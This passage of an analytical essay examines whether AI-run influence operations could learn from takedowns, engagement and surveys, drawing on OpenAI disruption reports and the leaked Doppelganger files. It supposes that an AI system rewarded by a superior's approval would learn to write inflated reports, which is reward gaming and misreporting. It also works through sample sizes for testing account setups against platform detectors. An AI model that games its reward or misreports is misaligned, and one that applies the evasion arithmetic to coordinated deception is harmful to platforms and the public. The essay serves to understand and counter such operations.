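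- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

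The covert chatbot is the closer match to an influence operation, because its users had not agreed to a political argument. The match isn't exact, because the chatbot had to wait for the user to bring up its topic, while an operation can raise its topic as often as its operators want. On the other hand, the users had chosen to talk to the chatbot, and most people who come across a fake account's post scroll past it.

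An operator might try open conversations instead, but few people take part. Tadepalli cites a 2026 campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and only 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied had moved 21 points, as far as the people in the open conversations, the average shift among all the voters texted would be about 0.36 points (0.017 × 21). That is too small to show in the totals, although the campaign would know which few people to survey.

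### Persuasion as a feedback signal

Persuasion does well on one of the five properties of a signal, *fit with the operator's real goal*, when that goal is to change minds. It does poorly on the other four.

The *delay* depends on when the operator measures the effect, and there may be no good time to do it. Coppock, Green and Porter note that the effects of political messages tend to fade quickly. A survey the day after a message may detect a change that will be gone in two weeks, while a survey at the end of the campaign may miss a message that worked well for a few days. But a removed account normally stays removed, so an operator who checks late still gets the right answer.

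Noise is probably the worst problem. The weekly experiments of Coppock, Hill and Vavreck each had 1,000 or 2,000 participants, more than most operators could survey, yet their estimates ranged from nearly half a point in the wrong direction to 0.43 points in the right one. The 0.43 figure comes from the *Errata*, which corrects a higher one in the original paper. Most of this spread was probably chance, because the estimates varied no more than random sampling would produce.

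An operator who had run only the experiment with the highest estimate would think they had found an advertisement about nine times as persuasive as the average. The paper uses these estimates to warn about journals publishing only striking results. Software that tests many messages and keeps the highest scorer can also mistake a lucky result for a persuasive message, and will then write more messages like it. Larger experiments would reduce the noise, and a reward model trained on many experiments could too.

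The same study suggests another reason why an AI-run operation might improve slowly at persuading. After allowing for chance, the real effects of the advertisements had an estimated standard deviation of 0.07 points on the five-point scale. If that estimate is right, an advertisement two standard deviations better than average would move a candidate's rating by about 0.19 points, which is four times the average but still small. If messages differ so little, even perfect feedback on which was best would bring only a small gain. The argument about AI-run operations is that the feedback makes progress slow, but the small differences between messages may be part of the cause. However, professionals made all of these advertisements, and the posts of an influence operation may vary much more in quality.

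Businesses also struggle to measure persuasion, even though they have better data than any influence operator. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 field experiments by American retailers and brokerages that had spent $2.8 million on the advertising. According to a World Bank blog post on the research, the retailers could randomise which individuals received the advertisements, and the experiments typically covered more than a million customers. The companies also had detailed sales records, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was still more than 100 percentage points wide. A company whose true return was zero might have been unable to tell whether it had lost half its money or made a 50% profit.

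The returns to advertising are hard to measure because an advertisement costs very little per person and needs to raise sales only slightly to pay for itself, while sales vary enormously from one customer to the next. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of individual sales was commonly ten times the average. If customers spent $10 each on average, most might buy nothing and a few might spend hundreds, which would hide an extra 20 cents per customer from the advertisement. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), Lewis and Rao write that classical theories assume a firm gets reliable signals about how its choices affect its profits, which is typically untrue for advertising.

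An operator with a good survey would face less noise than a retailer measuring the effect of its advertisements, because answers on a five-point scale can't vary as widely as spending does. But few operators have a good survey, and none have a record of their readers' beliefs comparable to a retailer's sales records. Companies keep buying advertisements despite the noise, and operators can likewise keep posting for years without knowing whether it works.

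*Cost per observation* is high but not prohibitive. Bail and colleagues paid each respondent the equivalent of $11 for the first survey and $12 for the second, or about $28,500 for 1,239 people. Only 44 of them had newly interacted with a Russian account, which works out to roughly $650 for each of the 44, though the surveys also served another study. A government could easily afford that. It could hardly afford to pay as much for every variation of every post, which would be ideal for software that learns by trial and error.

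*Credit assignment* is usually hopeless because, as the 2016 feeds show, people see too many other messages. Invented stories are an exception. OpenAI banned the account of a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who described an operation that had spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a living dissident. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported in 2023 that claims of his death were circulating. If a story has only one source, anyone who repeats it must have got it from there, directly or indirectly. That makes a rumour much easier to trace than a gradual change of opinion, but tracing it doesn't show that it changed anyone's attitudes. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) reviews the long debate on this point, in which many thinkers and scientists have held that people often revise their factual beliefs but change settled opinions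 slowly.

### Why engagement is a tempting substitute

Likes and views are fast and free, and every post has its own count. Similar numbers have misled advertisers. In *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, Lewis, Rao and Reiley name clicks as the leading example of the new metrics that spread through online advertising, and they distinguish such metrics from experiments that measure what an advertisement caused people to do.

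The case OpenAI named "Fish Food", about the Russian content farm whose posts drew such different numbers of views, shows how badly view counts can mislead. The farm supplied material to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, and to accounts with no declared connection to it. A user once had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The most and least successful of the six compare as follows.

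| | Most-viewed tweet | Least-viewed tweet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | Over 150,000 | 57 | About 2,600 to 1 |
| Followers of the account | Over 600,000 | 827 | About 700 to 1 |
| Views per follower | About 0.25 | About 0.07 | About 3.6 to 1 |

OpenAI thought follower counts were a more likely explanation for the gap than AI authorship, which all six tweets had in common. Follower counts account for most of the gap, but the first tweet still did more than three times as well per follower as the last. The first tweet may have been better worded or better timed, its account may have had more attentive followers, or X may have been demoting the last tweet's account. Each text appeared on only one account, so these tweets alone don't show how much of the difference came from the writing and how much from the account.

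Operations also distort their own engagement counts by reacting to their own content. OpenAI matched four Telegram posts to another batch from the same user, and two of the four posts quoted the other two. In the campaign about the Russian cult leader in Argentina, fake accounts posted most of their comments under articles the operation had produced. Operators who keep good records can subtract reactions from accounts they control, but a contractor paid to produce engagement has little reason to do so.

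Genuine reactions have a different flaw. They come disproportionately from people who already agree. Bail and colleagues found that the best predictor of interacting with the Russian accounts was how far a person's political network already leaned towards their own party. About 11% of the people in the study had directly engaged with one of the accounts, for example by liking or retweeting a post. An operator would have been pleased with that figure. Bail and colleagues point out that outside claims of great Russian influence also rested largely on such counts, and on readings of what the accounts had posted. The surveys found no sign that the interactions had changed anybody's views, but they covered too few people to rule out a small change.

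An AI system that learned from likes would tend to get better at pleasing supporters. If it also learned from replies, it might learn to start arguments, since an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. Neither would necessarily persuade anyone who disagreed, and starting arguments might harden their opposition.

Very low engagement is more informative about persuasion than high engagement. The Chinese police-linked user whom OpenAI banned had also reported on a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister. OpenAI found matching videos on YouTube, and none had more than four views. The tweets typically had no reactions. These figures are enough to show, without a survey, that the posts persuaded practically no one. An operator can also use view counts to find out which posts aren't being seen and try to get them seen. The conclusion about AI-run operations therefore needs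 revising, because they could learn to attract attention as well as to avoid removal. A larger audience could mean more changed minds in total, even if each post became no more persuasive.

### When persuasion is not the goal

Many operations don't try to change anyone's opinion, and their success may be much easier to see. The reports that the Chinese user asked ChatGPT to edit referred to more than 100 tactics, which the user called "cyber special operations". Some were ordinary propaganda, but others aimed to frighten dissidents, fill critical conversations with irrelevant posts, or get critics' accounts restricted.

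Harassment has a visible result, because the target may stop posting. The operator knows whom to watch and can check every day. The user claimed that one effort, which included thousands of complaints to X about a critic named Hui Bo, led the platform to restrict his account. The operator wanted to cause the kind of penalty that other operators try to avoid, and could use the platform's enforcement as feedback. Software could learn from results like these far more easily than from opinion surveys.

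An AI targeting a single dissident could still learn the wrong lessons from its results. The report of Hui's restriction comes from the people who wanted credit for it. A dissident who goes quiet may be ill, busy or using another platform, and one who keeps posting may be badly frightened. It is easier to work out what caused a change in one target than in a million voters, but it is still difficult, especially when the target also faces threats offline or to their family.

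How much of a topic an operator has flooded is even easier to measure, because they can search for a hashtag and count how many of the posts are theirs. The count doesn't show whether people looking for the original discussion gave up or found it somewhere else, which is almost as hard to discover as a change of opinion.

Some operators mainly want to look powerful. Eady and colleagues acknowledge that foreign campaigns can succeed through second-order effects, in which the public reaction to the interference has more effect than the posts. An operator who wants that reaction can follow it in newspapers and official statements, often within days. The operator also has to convince only a small audience, largely journalists and politicians who publish their opinions. But few of these reactions are to a single post. Most come after someone exposes the operation, so an operator who wants to look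 powerful might have reason to welcome a well-publicised takedown.

The argument's second step, that operators learn slowly if at all whether they changed minds, therefore holds for operations that try to persuade a broad public. It is much weaker for operations that aim to harass people, flood online discussion or show off. An AI-run operation with one of these goals could get fairly clear feedback on both whether its accounts survive and whether it is achieving its goal.

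## How much data each signal needs

An operator can still learn from a noisy signal by collecting enough of it. To find out whether a new way of setting up accounts keeps more of them online, or whether a new message persuades more people, they can try the old version on one group and the new version on another, then compare the results. A standard statistical formula gives the group sizes needed for either test, so the data requirements for takedowns and persuasion can be compared directly.

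### The formula

Some outcomes have only two values: an account survives the week or it doesn't, and a person agrees or doesn't. For these, the size of each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give this formula for comparing, say, the pass rates of two exams. Its terms work as follows:

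- **p₁ and p₂** are the proportions the operator expects in the two groups, such as 0.50 and 0.40 if half the accounts survive with one setup and 40% with the other.
- **p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)** is the noise. Each half is largest when the proportion is 0.5, and falls to zero when every account or person has the same outcome.
- **(p₁ − p₂)²** is the square of the difference the operator hopes to detect. Because of the square, a difference half as large takes four times as many accounts or people.
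- **1.96** limits false alarms. If the two versions are equally good, chance will produce a "significant" difference in only 5% of tests.
- **0.84** limits misses. If the difference is as large as expected, the test will detect it 80% of the time. The *Statistical primer* lists 1.28 as the value for 90%, which would make each group about a third larger.

### Four worked cases

The survival rates, the 50% starting point and the 69% used below are invented for illustration. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found the 1-point and 21-point effects for covert and open chatbot persuasion.

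| Comparison | p₁ | p₂ | Size of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly account survival with two setups | 50% | 40% | About 385 accounts |
| Agreement without and with weak persuasion | 50% | 51% | About 39,000 people |
| Agreement without and with strong persuasion | 50% | 71% | About 82 people |
| Agreement after each of two strong messages | 71% | 69% | About 8,200 people |

In the first case, the noise is 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.49. Dividing this by the squared difference, 0.01, gives 49, and multiplying by 2.8² gives 384.2, which rounds up to 385. In the second case, the noise is almost the same but the difference is a tenth as large, so each group must be about a hundred times larger.

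The first two cases fit the argument about AI-run operations well, but the third does not, because an operator needs fewer people to detect strong persuasion than it needs accounts to detect a 10-point difference in survival. The argument's second step therefore depends on the size of the persuasive effect.

It also depends on whether the operator can get people to answer a survey. The 2017 study of Russian Twitter accounts paid $11 for each first response. At that rate, surveying both groups would cost about $1,800 in the third case and about $860,000 in the second. Those totals count only completed answers, so if 40% of people respond, as in an example from Naqvi and colleagues, the second case takes nearly 200,000 invitations. An operator who can't survey the audience at all learns nothing from either test, however large the effect is.

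The fourth case matters most for improvement because an operator who already has a strong message can get better only by finding a slightly stronger one. That requires testing about a hundred times as many people as finding out that the first message works. When Chen and colleagues compared seven leading AI models, they found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. If they divided participants evenly, each model had at most about 2,700. With yes-or-no answers, groups of that size can reliably reveal gaps of about 3.5 percentage points, but not 2.

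As with persuasion, small changes in evasion take far more data to detect than large ones. If a new detector cuts survival from 90% to 10%, the formula gives three accounts per group. The approximation is poor for such small numbers, but a drop that large would be obvious with little or no statistical analysis. To detect a rise in survival from 50% to 51%, an operator would need 39,000 accounts per group, the same number as for people. Takedowns are therefore a good signal for finding and fixing large mistakes, but a much poorer one for making small refinements.

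### Accounts that fall together

The formula treats each account as a separate piece of evidence. Since platforms often remove whole networks at once, 20 removals may reflect only one mistake. Researchers have the same problem when they test a teaching method on whole classes, because students in one class tend to have similar results. They multiply the sample size by a correction called the design effect:

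design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of accounts in each network and *ρ* is the correlation between takedowns within a network, which is 0 if accounts are taken down independently and 1 if each network's accounts all survive or are all taken down together. If *ρ* is 0.5 and the overall survival rate is 50%, an account has a 75% chance of being taken down in any week when a given other account in its network is taken down.

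For networks of 20 accounts and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The first case needs about 4,000 accounts per group instead of 385, or roughly 200 networks for each setup. The Israeli for-hire operation that Meta removed in early 2026 had about 1,260 accounts and Pages, enough for 63 such networks.

The correlation of 0.5 is another illustrative input, and it is high compared with other fields. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations in practice between 0 and 0.20. At 0.20, the operator would need about 1,800 accounts per group. Takedowns may be more correlated than outcomes in education, because platforms come close to removing a whole network when one of its accounts breaks the rules. If every network were removed as a whole, the operator would need about 385 networks per group, or 7,700 accounts.

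An operator might try to get around this by using both setups within each network, but that works only if takedowns of accounts in the same network are partly independent.

People in the same chat group may give correlated answers, which increases the sample needed. If an operator sent each message to whole chat groups of 20, and the correlation within them was 0.05, the required sample would be multiplied by 1.95 (the design effect). The second case would then need about 76,000 people per experimental group. An operator who could assign messages to people individually would avoid this increase.

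Applying the 0.5 correction to accounts but not to people shrinks the gap between the first two cases from a hundredfold to about tenfold. This weakens the first step of the argument, about takedowns, because one operation may not have enough networks to learn which setup is safer.

### Learning rounds in a year

A learner that can build on each result benefits from frequent results. An operator can complete 52 week-long tests of account setups in a year, but only six persuasion tests if each runs for eight weeks, as the covert chatbot experiment did. This gives evasion a large advantage even if both kinds of test are equally informative.

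The one-week round, however, suits accounts that are removed quickly. If 40% of accounts survive a week, about 12% are removed each day, and if 50% survive, about 9% are, so the better setup in the first case cuts the removal rate by roughly a quarter. In the Twitter experiment by Freitas and colleagues, the 120 accounts were removed at only about 1.3% a day. At that rate, a one-week test would need about 2,600 accounts per group to detect the same proportional cut, even if each removal were independent of the others. An eight-week test would need about 420, but the operator could then run no more rounds a year using takedowns than using the covert persuasion test.

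Platforms remove some accounts much faster. In slides for *Deep Entity Classification*, Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021) report that Facebook took down 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most within minutes of registration. An operator could run many rounds of trial and error a day against a check like that, but would mainly learn how to open an account, which is only the first step toward changing someone's mind.

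Persuasion tests can also be quick if the operator surveys people straight after a conversation, but the effects tend to fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved people's attitudes by 12.9 points immediately after the conversation, but only 1.9 points remained when the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026. If these were percentage-point increases in the share of people who agreed, from a baseline of 50%, the operator would need about 230 people per group to detect the immediate effect and about 10,900 to detect the lasting one.

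An operator who cares only about an election next week can use the immediate survey result. For lasting change, quick surveys are only a proxy, because they could favour messages that win brief agreement over ones that stay with people. The experiment doesn't show how often the immediate and lasting effects differ.

### When the detector changes

An operator whose setup survives learns something about the detector the platform was using that week. Stein and colleagues describe how, at Facebook, the data used to train a detector becomes less relevant as attacks change. The operator's data likewise becomes less relevant when the detector changes.

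*Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* (Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues, 2020) gives an idea of how fast a classifier can become unreliable. The team built one to judge whether accounts that had passed Facebook's identity checks were real. In March 2018, human reviewers agreed with 76% of its "real" verdicts. By June they agreed with only 25%, because one of its main clues no longer separated real accounts from fake ones. The paper attributes this to changes unrelated to the team's work, so it isn't proof that attackers had learned to beat the classifier.

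Its replacement did better, but the share of its "fake" classifications that reviewers accepted also fell, from 66% in July to 42% in September. This time Kozlov and colleagues thought attackers might be leaving accounts idle because detection had improved elsewhere on Facebook. The team then switched to a version retrained daily on labels from the previous few weeks.

Facebook used these classifiers to evaluate its own experiments, not to remove accounts. It gave two groups of suspected accounts different identity checks and compared how many fake accounts passed. The team says that detecting subtle changes took thousands of human labels per experiment, and it built the classifier partly to avoid needing so many labels. Facebook could draw on an enormous supply of suspicious accounts, but an operator running the same kind of comparison has only their own.

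Facebook also kept giving a small share of accounts the old checks after it introduced new ones. Comparing the two groups again later let it see whether a new check was losing its effect, and it found three cases in which attackers had adapted. Attackers clearly learn from enforcement, but the platform can detect this and change the check again.

How quickly attackers adapt depends on what the detector examines. Facebook had seen attackers adapt to new detectors within hours. It then introduced the system that Xu and colleagues describe, which used more than 20,000 facts about each account, many drawn from the accounts and groups around it. A spammer can easily send fewer friend requests, but can't control how many their friends send. The team saw no sign that attackers were adapting during a month of measurements. A month is a short test, but it shows that operators don't necessarily learn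 more from having more takedowns to study.

Detector changes reduce the value of 52 rounds a year. If a platform changed its detector completely every four weeks, an operator could use at most the last four weekly results, and an eight-week test of account survival would be out of date before it ended. In practice, most updates are partial, so some old lessons remain useful.

Persuasion results probably stay useful longer than takedown results. News can make an argument obsolete, and people tire of hearing it, but the public doesn't adapt as quickly as a detection system that a company retrains every day. An operator who ran six good persuasion tests in a year might be able to pool them, which would partly make up for having so few.

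### A good guess is often enough

The formula gives the amount of data a scientist would want before announcing a result. According to Naqvi and colleagues, its usual settings weight a false alarm about four times as heavily as a miss. An operator choosing between two messages has no reason to use that weighting, because someone who mistakenly prefers one of two equally good messages loses nothing.

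Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, worked out how large a test should be for a marketer who wants the best overall result rather than proof. The marketer tries two messages on part of the audience, then sends the more successful one to everyone else. A larger test makes the choice more reliable but leaves fewer people to benefit from it. The best size for each group is

n* = √[(N/4)(s/σ)² + (¾(s/σ)²)²] − ¾(s/σ)²

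where *N* is the whole audience, *s* is the standard deviation of individual responses and *σ* is the standard deviation of the true average results of different messages.

Suppose an operator can reach 100,000 people, about half of them agree, and agreement rates vary across messages with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Then *s* is 0.5, *σ* is 0.01, and the best test has 6,250 people in each group, less than a sixth of the 39,000 in the second case. The operator would choose the better message about 82% of the time, and about 420 more people would agree than if the operator had chosen at random. Testing 39,000 people in each group would make the choice more reliable but leave only 22,000 people to receive the winning message, so the gain would be only about 120.

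An operator can therefore learn from much less data than the standard formula implies. This also applies to evasion. With 1,000 independent accounts and survival rates that vary across setups with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the best test has about 63 accounts per group. The best test is even smaller if the detector is likely to change soon, because fewer of the remaining accounts would benefit from the result.

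Even the smaller persuasion test would cost about $140,000 for 12,500 answers at $11 each, or roughly $330 for each extra person who agreed. Surveying the same people before and after the message could reduce the number needed, because much of the noise comes from existing differences between people. If the correlation between a person's two answers were 0.7, the change in their answer would have 60% of the variance of a single answer, and the operator would need only 60% as many people.

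A test of this kind also has no group that receives neither message. The operator learns which message probably does better, but not whether either does better than sending nothing. If both put people off, the operator could spend the year choosing the less off-putting one.

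## What operators record and what they change

Operators improve only by noticing results, recording them and changing what they do. Outsiders seldom see whether this happens. Most of the evidence comes from leaked files and from internal reports that operators asked ChatGPT to edit, which allowed OpenAI to read them.

### What goes into the records

The Chinese user whom OpenAI linked to law enforcement kept fairly good figures. According to OpenAI, the user noted that platforms had removed almost 200 accounts within the first few days of the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister. In another update, the user counted more than 50,000 posts by their unit on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, had drawn more than 300 shares or comments.

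The user reported these results even though they were poor, and a manager could have learned from both. Losing 200 accounts in a few days suggests a mistake large enough to notice with little data. The 150 posts in the engagement count might be worth imitating, though some of their shares may have come from the unit's own accounts. Neither figure shows whether anyone in Japan came to think less of Takaichi, and OpenAI mentions no attempt to find out.

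The reports also tracked individual targets, and mentioned dissidents who had lost followers, posted less or given up altogether. OpenAI couldn't confirm most of this, and three of the X accounts that the unit had targeted were still active at the end of November 2025. One entry described an unfinished experiment in which operators forged documents from an American county court in the hope of triggering a takedown. An official noted that they had not completed the attempt but that it showed potential. Keeping notes like these is part of what an organisation needs to do to improve.

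The Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm that works for the Kremlin, kept a different kind of record. SDA and another contractor, Struktura, ran Doppelganger, in which they copied the websites of newspapers such as the Washington Post, planted their own story on each copy, and posted social media comments linking to it. In August 2024 an anonymous source gave German and Estonian journalists about 3,000 of SDA's files. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, read the files and discusses them in the podcast *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024).

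Much of what SDA counted was its own output. In a leaked report described by the investigative outlet VSquare, SDA claimed 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024 and 39,899 pieces of content, including 4,641 videos. A project aimed at Germany and France had quotas of 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments on articles.

It is hard to believe that people wrote the claimed 33.9 million comments. That is about 280,000 a day, or 35,000 for each of the eight "commentators" VSquare lists on the staff. Software could have posted that many, but Rid took mistakes and irregular delays in the comment logs as signs that people had done the work by hand. He and VSquare may be describing different parts of the operation. If they aren't, the total is greatly inflated.

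SDA's staff usually took a screenshot of a comment straight after posting it. The screenshot proves to a client that the comment existed, but it can't show whether the platform later removed it or whether anybody read it. A firm that records its work this way loses most of the information it could get from takedowns and persuasion results.

Delfi Estonia obtained a newer leak that includes the firm's plans for 2026, and the targets are much the same. *Projects 2026*, the Khodorkovsky blog's translation of the planning file, lists monthly targets of 230 texts, 500 images and 300 social media posts for a fake think tank with four websites, and 540 videos for a French news project. Another project, which is to place 2,000 messages a month on social media, includes a monthly analysis of how far they spread. That is the closest thing in the plans to a measure of effect. These are SDA's own figures,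 and nobody has verified them.

At least one earlier target concerned public opinion. The newsletter writer pdjukes reports in *'Engineering Human Souls'* that SDA would count its work in Germany as a success if the AfD, a far-right party, polled at 20%. Unlike a quota of memes, this is a result a client might want. But without a comparison group, a system that learned from this number would mostly be responding to German politics rather than to the effects of SDA's work.

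### Exposure as proof of success

SDA made the case for its importance more simply, by collecting what its opponents wrote about it. One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports on the firm's work. In some internal documents, SDA boasted of this coverage before giving any figures for what it had done. A promotional video for Vladimir Putin's administration mentioned the exposure, and the name Doppelganger, in its first sentence.

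Rid thinks SDA was right that the coverage helped it. The posts drew little engagement, but anxious reporting made a firm of about 100 people look like a serious threat, which helped it win more money from the Kremlin. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, reach a similar view from the same leak. They judge that some Western analyses overestimated the campaign's impact, and that countermeasures did not have the intended effects and SDA exploited them to strengthen its position.

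This complicates the argument about AI-run operations, which treats a takedown as a penalty. If a platform removes 1,000 cheap accounts and announces that it has stopped a dangerous Russian campaign, SDA loses the accounts but adds another press report to its list. The argument predicts that an AI system would learn to avoid takedowns, but one rewarded for press coverage might learn to get caught, and learn it quickly from such a clear signal.

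Exposure does not always help the operator. Rid still wants researchers to expose these campaigns, but soberly and together with action against their infrastructure. He thinks the leak probably embarrassed SDA in front of its funders, because it showed them how the firm really worked. A takedown notice that reports how small a campaign's audience really was should also be less useful to a contractor than one that only warns of a threat.

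### Reports to a paymaster

In an influence operation for hire, the contractor running the accounts sees the failed logins and view counts, but the client deciding how to respond often sees only the contractor's report. A contractor who wants the contract renewed has good reason to include whatever looks best, and the client has few ways to check the report.

*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI named "Dark Clark" and rated Category Five. The operators had ChatGPT write reports for their superior in which they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value", as Bot Mutiny reports.

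It isn't always possible to tell which claims were false. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports, for example, that the operators took credit for an invented story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Researchers had already linked both to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's organisation. OpenAI couldn't determine whether Politology was also behind Dark Clark. If it was, these two claims may have been true.

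SDA did much the same. Its staff sometimes suggested that an American politician had repeated one of their messages, without good evidence that she got it from them. SDA liked to amplify themes that were already popular, which made such claims easy to invent and hard to disprove. Rid decided he couldn't treat the firm's claims about what it had done as proof. He also notes that people in the Cold War exaggerated how easily they could measure the effect of covert propaganda, and later admitted they had done it for money and promotions.

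All this is evidence that contractors exaggerate their successes. It doesn't directly show that they also hide their losses, but they have an incentive to. Suppose a client pays for 400 comments and the platform removes 300 of them the next day. The contractor already has screenshots of all 400. If it reports the removals, it might have to do the work again, and preventing them next time would mean spending money on better accounts that the client isn't paying for. The contractor therefore knows about the removals but has no reason to respond to them, and it never tells the client, who might want to.

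The Chinese unit did report its losses. A police department may have less to fear from bad news than a firm that needs its contract renewed, or 200 accounts may have seemed few to an organisation that had thousands. Not everyone who reports to a superior hides failures, so it would be a mistake to treat SDA as typical.

Automation could make this problem better or worse. Software can log every post and removal without selecting what will please the client, so a client who could read the logs would depend much less on the contractor's honesty. A government that ran the system itself could do without the contractor. But if the system's reward came from a superior's approval of its reports, it would learn to write impressive reports. The Dark Clark operators had already used ChatGPT to write such reports, and Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR in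 *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that this shortcut had helped get them caught.

### Results from editors and officials

Some of the Dark Clark operators' boasts proved true. The operators reported that in May 2026 they posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. They said some schools sent back photographs. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish report on the subject, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested that Poland bar entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

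An operator can follow a story like this almost step by step without a survey. The photographs show that a school believed the email, the articles show that journalists picked up the event, and the politician's statement shows how far the story spread. Fake recordings gave similar results in Bolivia, where the government denied a claim that it was about to shut off water to La Paz. A government usually denies a rumour only when it fears that people believe it, though Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, treats such denials as a sign that a claim reached people, not that it changed their minds.

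The operators of "Bogus Bylines", the Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report, tried two methods, so the results can be compared. They pitched articles to editors under seven invented names and generated batches of social media comments. OpenAI found almost 100 published or republished articles across about a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The comments drew few likes, views or replies, Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

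OpenAI rated these results similarly to those of the Chinese operation that criticised American data centres.

| Activity | Breakout Scale | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Category Five | News stories about the Peruvian events, and a politician's reaction |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Category Four | Articles in about a dozen online outlets |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Category Two | Little engagement |
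| Data centre posts | Category One | Activity on one platform, with no sign of wider spread |

Few of the operations that OpenAI tracks rise above Category Two. Among the 30 it has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed content in real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Operators can learn this from OpenAI's report, but also from pitching to editors. An editor accepts, rejects or ignores each pitch, often within days, which gives operators a far better signal for improving a piece of writing than a post's view count.

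An editor's decision to publish an article shows only that one person thought it worth publishing, not that it persuaded readers. The Iranian articles often drew few comments or reactions once they were online. But editors reward prose that they take for honest work, and Linvill thinks AI helped the Iranians write prose of that quality. The argument leaves out this kind of feedback, which is fast, takes few resources to get, and depends on what the operator wrote, without requiring the operator to keep any social media accounts running.

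An operator learning from these results would presumably put more effort into articles and less into comments, but it isn't clear whether the Iranians did. The earliest article OpenAI found dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, so the method kept working for over a year. Middle East Monitor had published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. It took down their author pages after the operation was exposed, but posts by another invented author stayed up in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site.

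### After the takedowns

If the argument is right, operations that lose accounts should come back better hidden, with messages about as persuasive as before. They may instead buy new accounts and carry on without changing their methods.

Doppelganger has had more chances to learn from enforcement than almost any other operation. Researchers exposed it soon after it began in the summer of 2022, and repeatedly after that. In July 2023 the EU imposed sanctions on seven people and five organisations, including SDA. In May 2024 the research group EU DisinfoLab (2024) judged that defenders had managed to "wound but not kill" the operation, which kept adopting new tactics.

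Some of those tactics concerned evasion. Check First's *Influence by Design* (2025) reports that SDA ran more than 8,000 political advertisements on Meta's platforms, some of them after the sanctions. Check First blames Meta's weak checks on paid content, so the figure isn't simply a measure of SDA's skill. The operators also submitted altered advertisements after a refusal, which is better evidence that they were learning from Meta's filters. If so, what they learned has mostly stopped working, since Meta says it now typically blocks their advertisements in advance.

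The operators seem to have cared less about hiding their ordinary social media accounts. Researchers at Cardiff University describe very large numbers of disposable accounts, created in batches, which the operators could replace without knowing why a platform had removed them. The operators had less reason to find out on X. The German research centre CeMAS (2024) reported that X had not responded consistently to repeated alerts about the campaigns and that the posts remained available.

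There is even less sign of improvement in persuasion. To understand its audiences, SDA had 20 to 25 people, up to a quarter of its staff, monitoring the press, Telegram groups and social media debates in the countries it targeted. They learned which issues divided people, such as heating costs and immigration in Germany. But Rid thinks the firm was less ambitious than the Soviet services, which tried to trick real journalists in order to reach their readers. SDA instead copied newspapers' websites and had to find readers itself, and its amplification was tiny by comparison. Overall, Doppelganger mostly replaced what it lost and learned some evasion on the platform that resisted it most, but there is little sign that it learned to persuade.

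SDA's plans for 2026 suggest that hiding now matters more to the firm. The English website of the fake think tank is already online, but the German, French and Spanish versions have to wait until staff finish work on concealment and security. The same file describes new ways of reaching people, including imitations of Wikipedia that SDA hopes will influence search results and AI systems. The plans show only what SDA intends to do, but they are the clearest sign in the leaked material that it puts hiding before expansion, as one would expect from the argument.

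Three older cases give mixed support. Twitter removed more than 7,000 accounts linked to Turkey's ruling party in June 2020. In *Information Operations in Turkey*, Merhi, Rajtmajer and Lee then found live accounts that appeared to belong to the same network, including direct successors to removed accounts. They concluded that the operators had built the network to withstand mass removals. Twitter later suspended about 30% of the accounts the researchers had collected.

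That is learning about enforcement but not quite learning to hide, since the accounts used open signs of membership to find one another and the researchers could follow the same signs. Such a network survives because its members can regroup after a takedown. The study doesn't measure whether anyone found the new accounts more convincing than the old ones.

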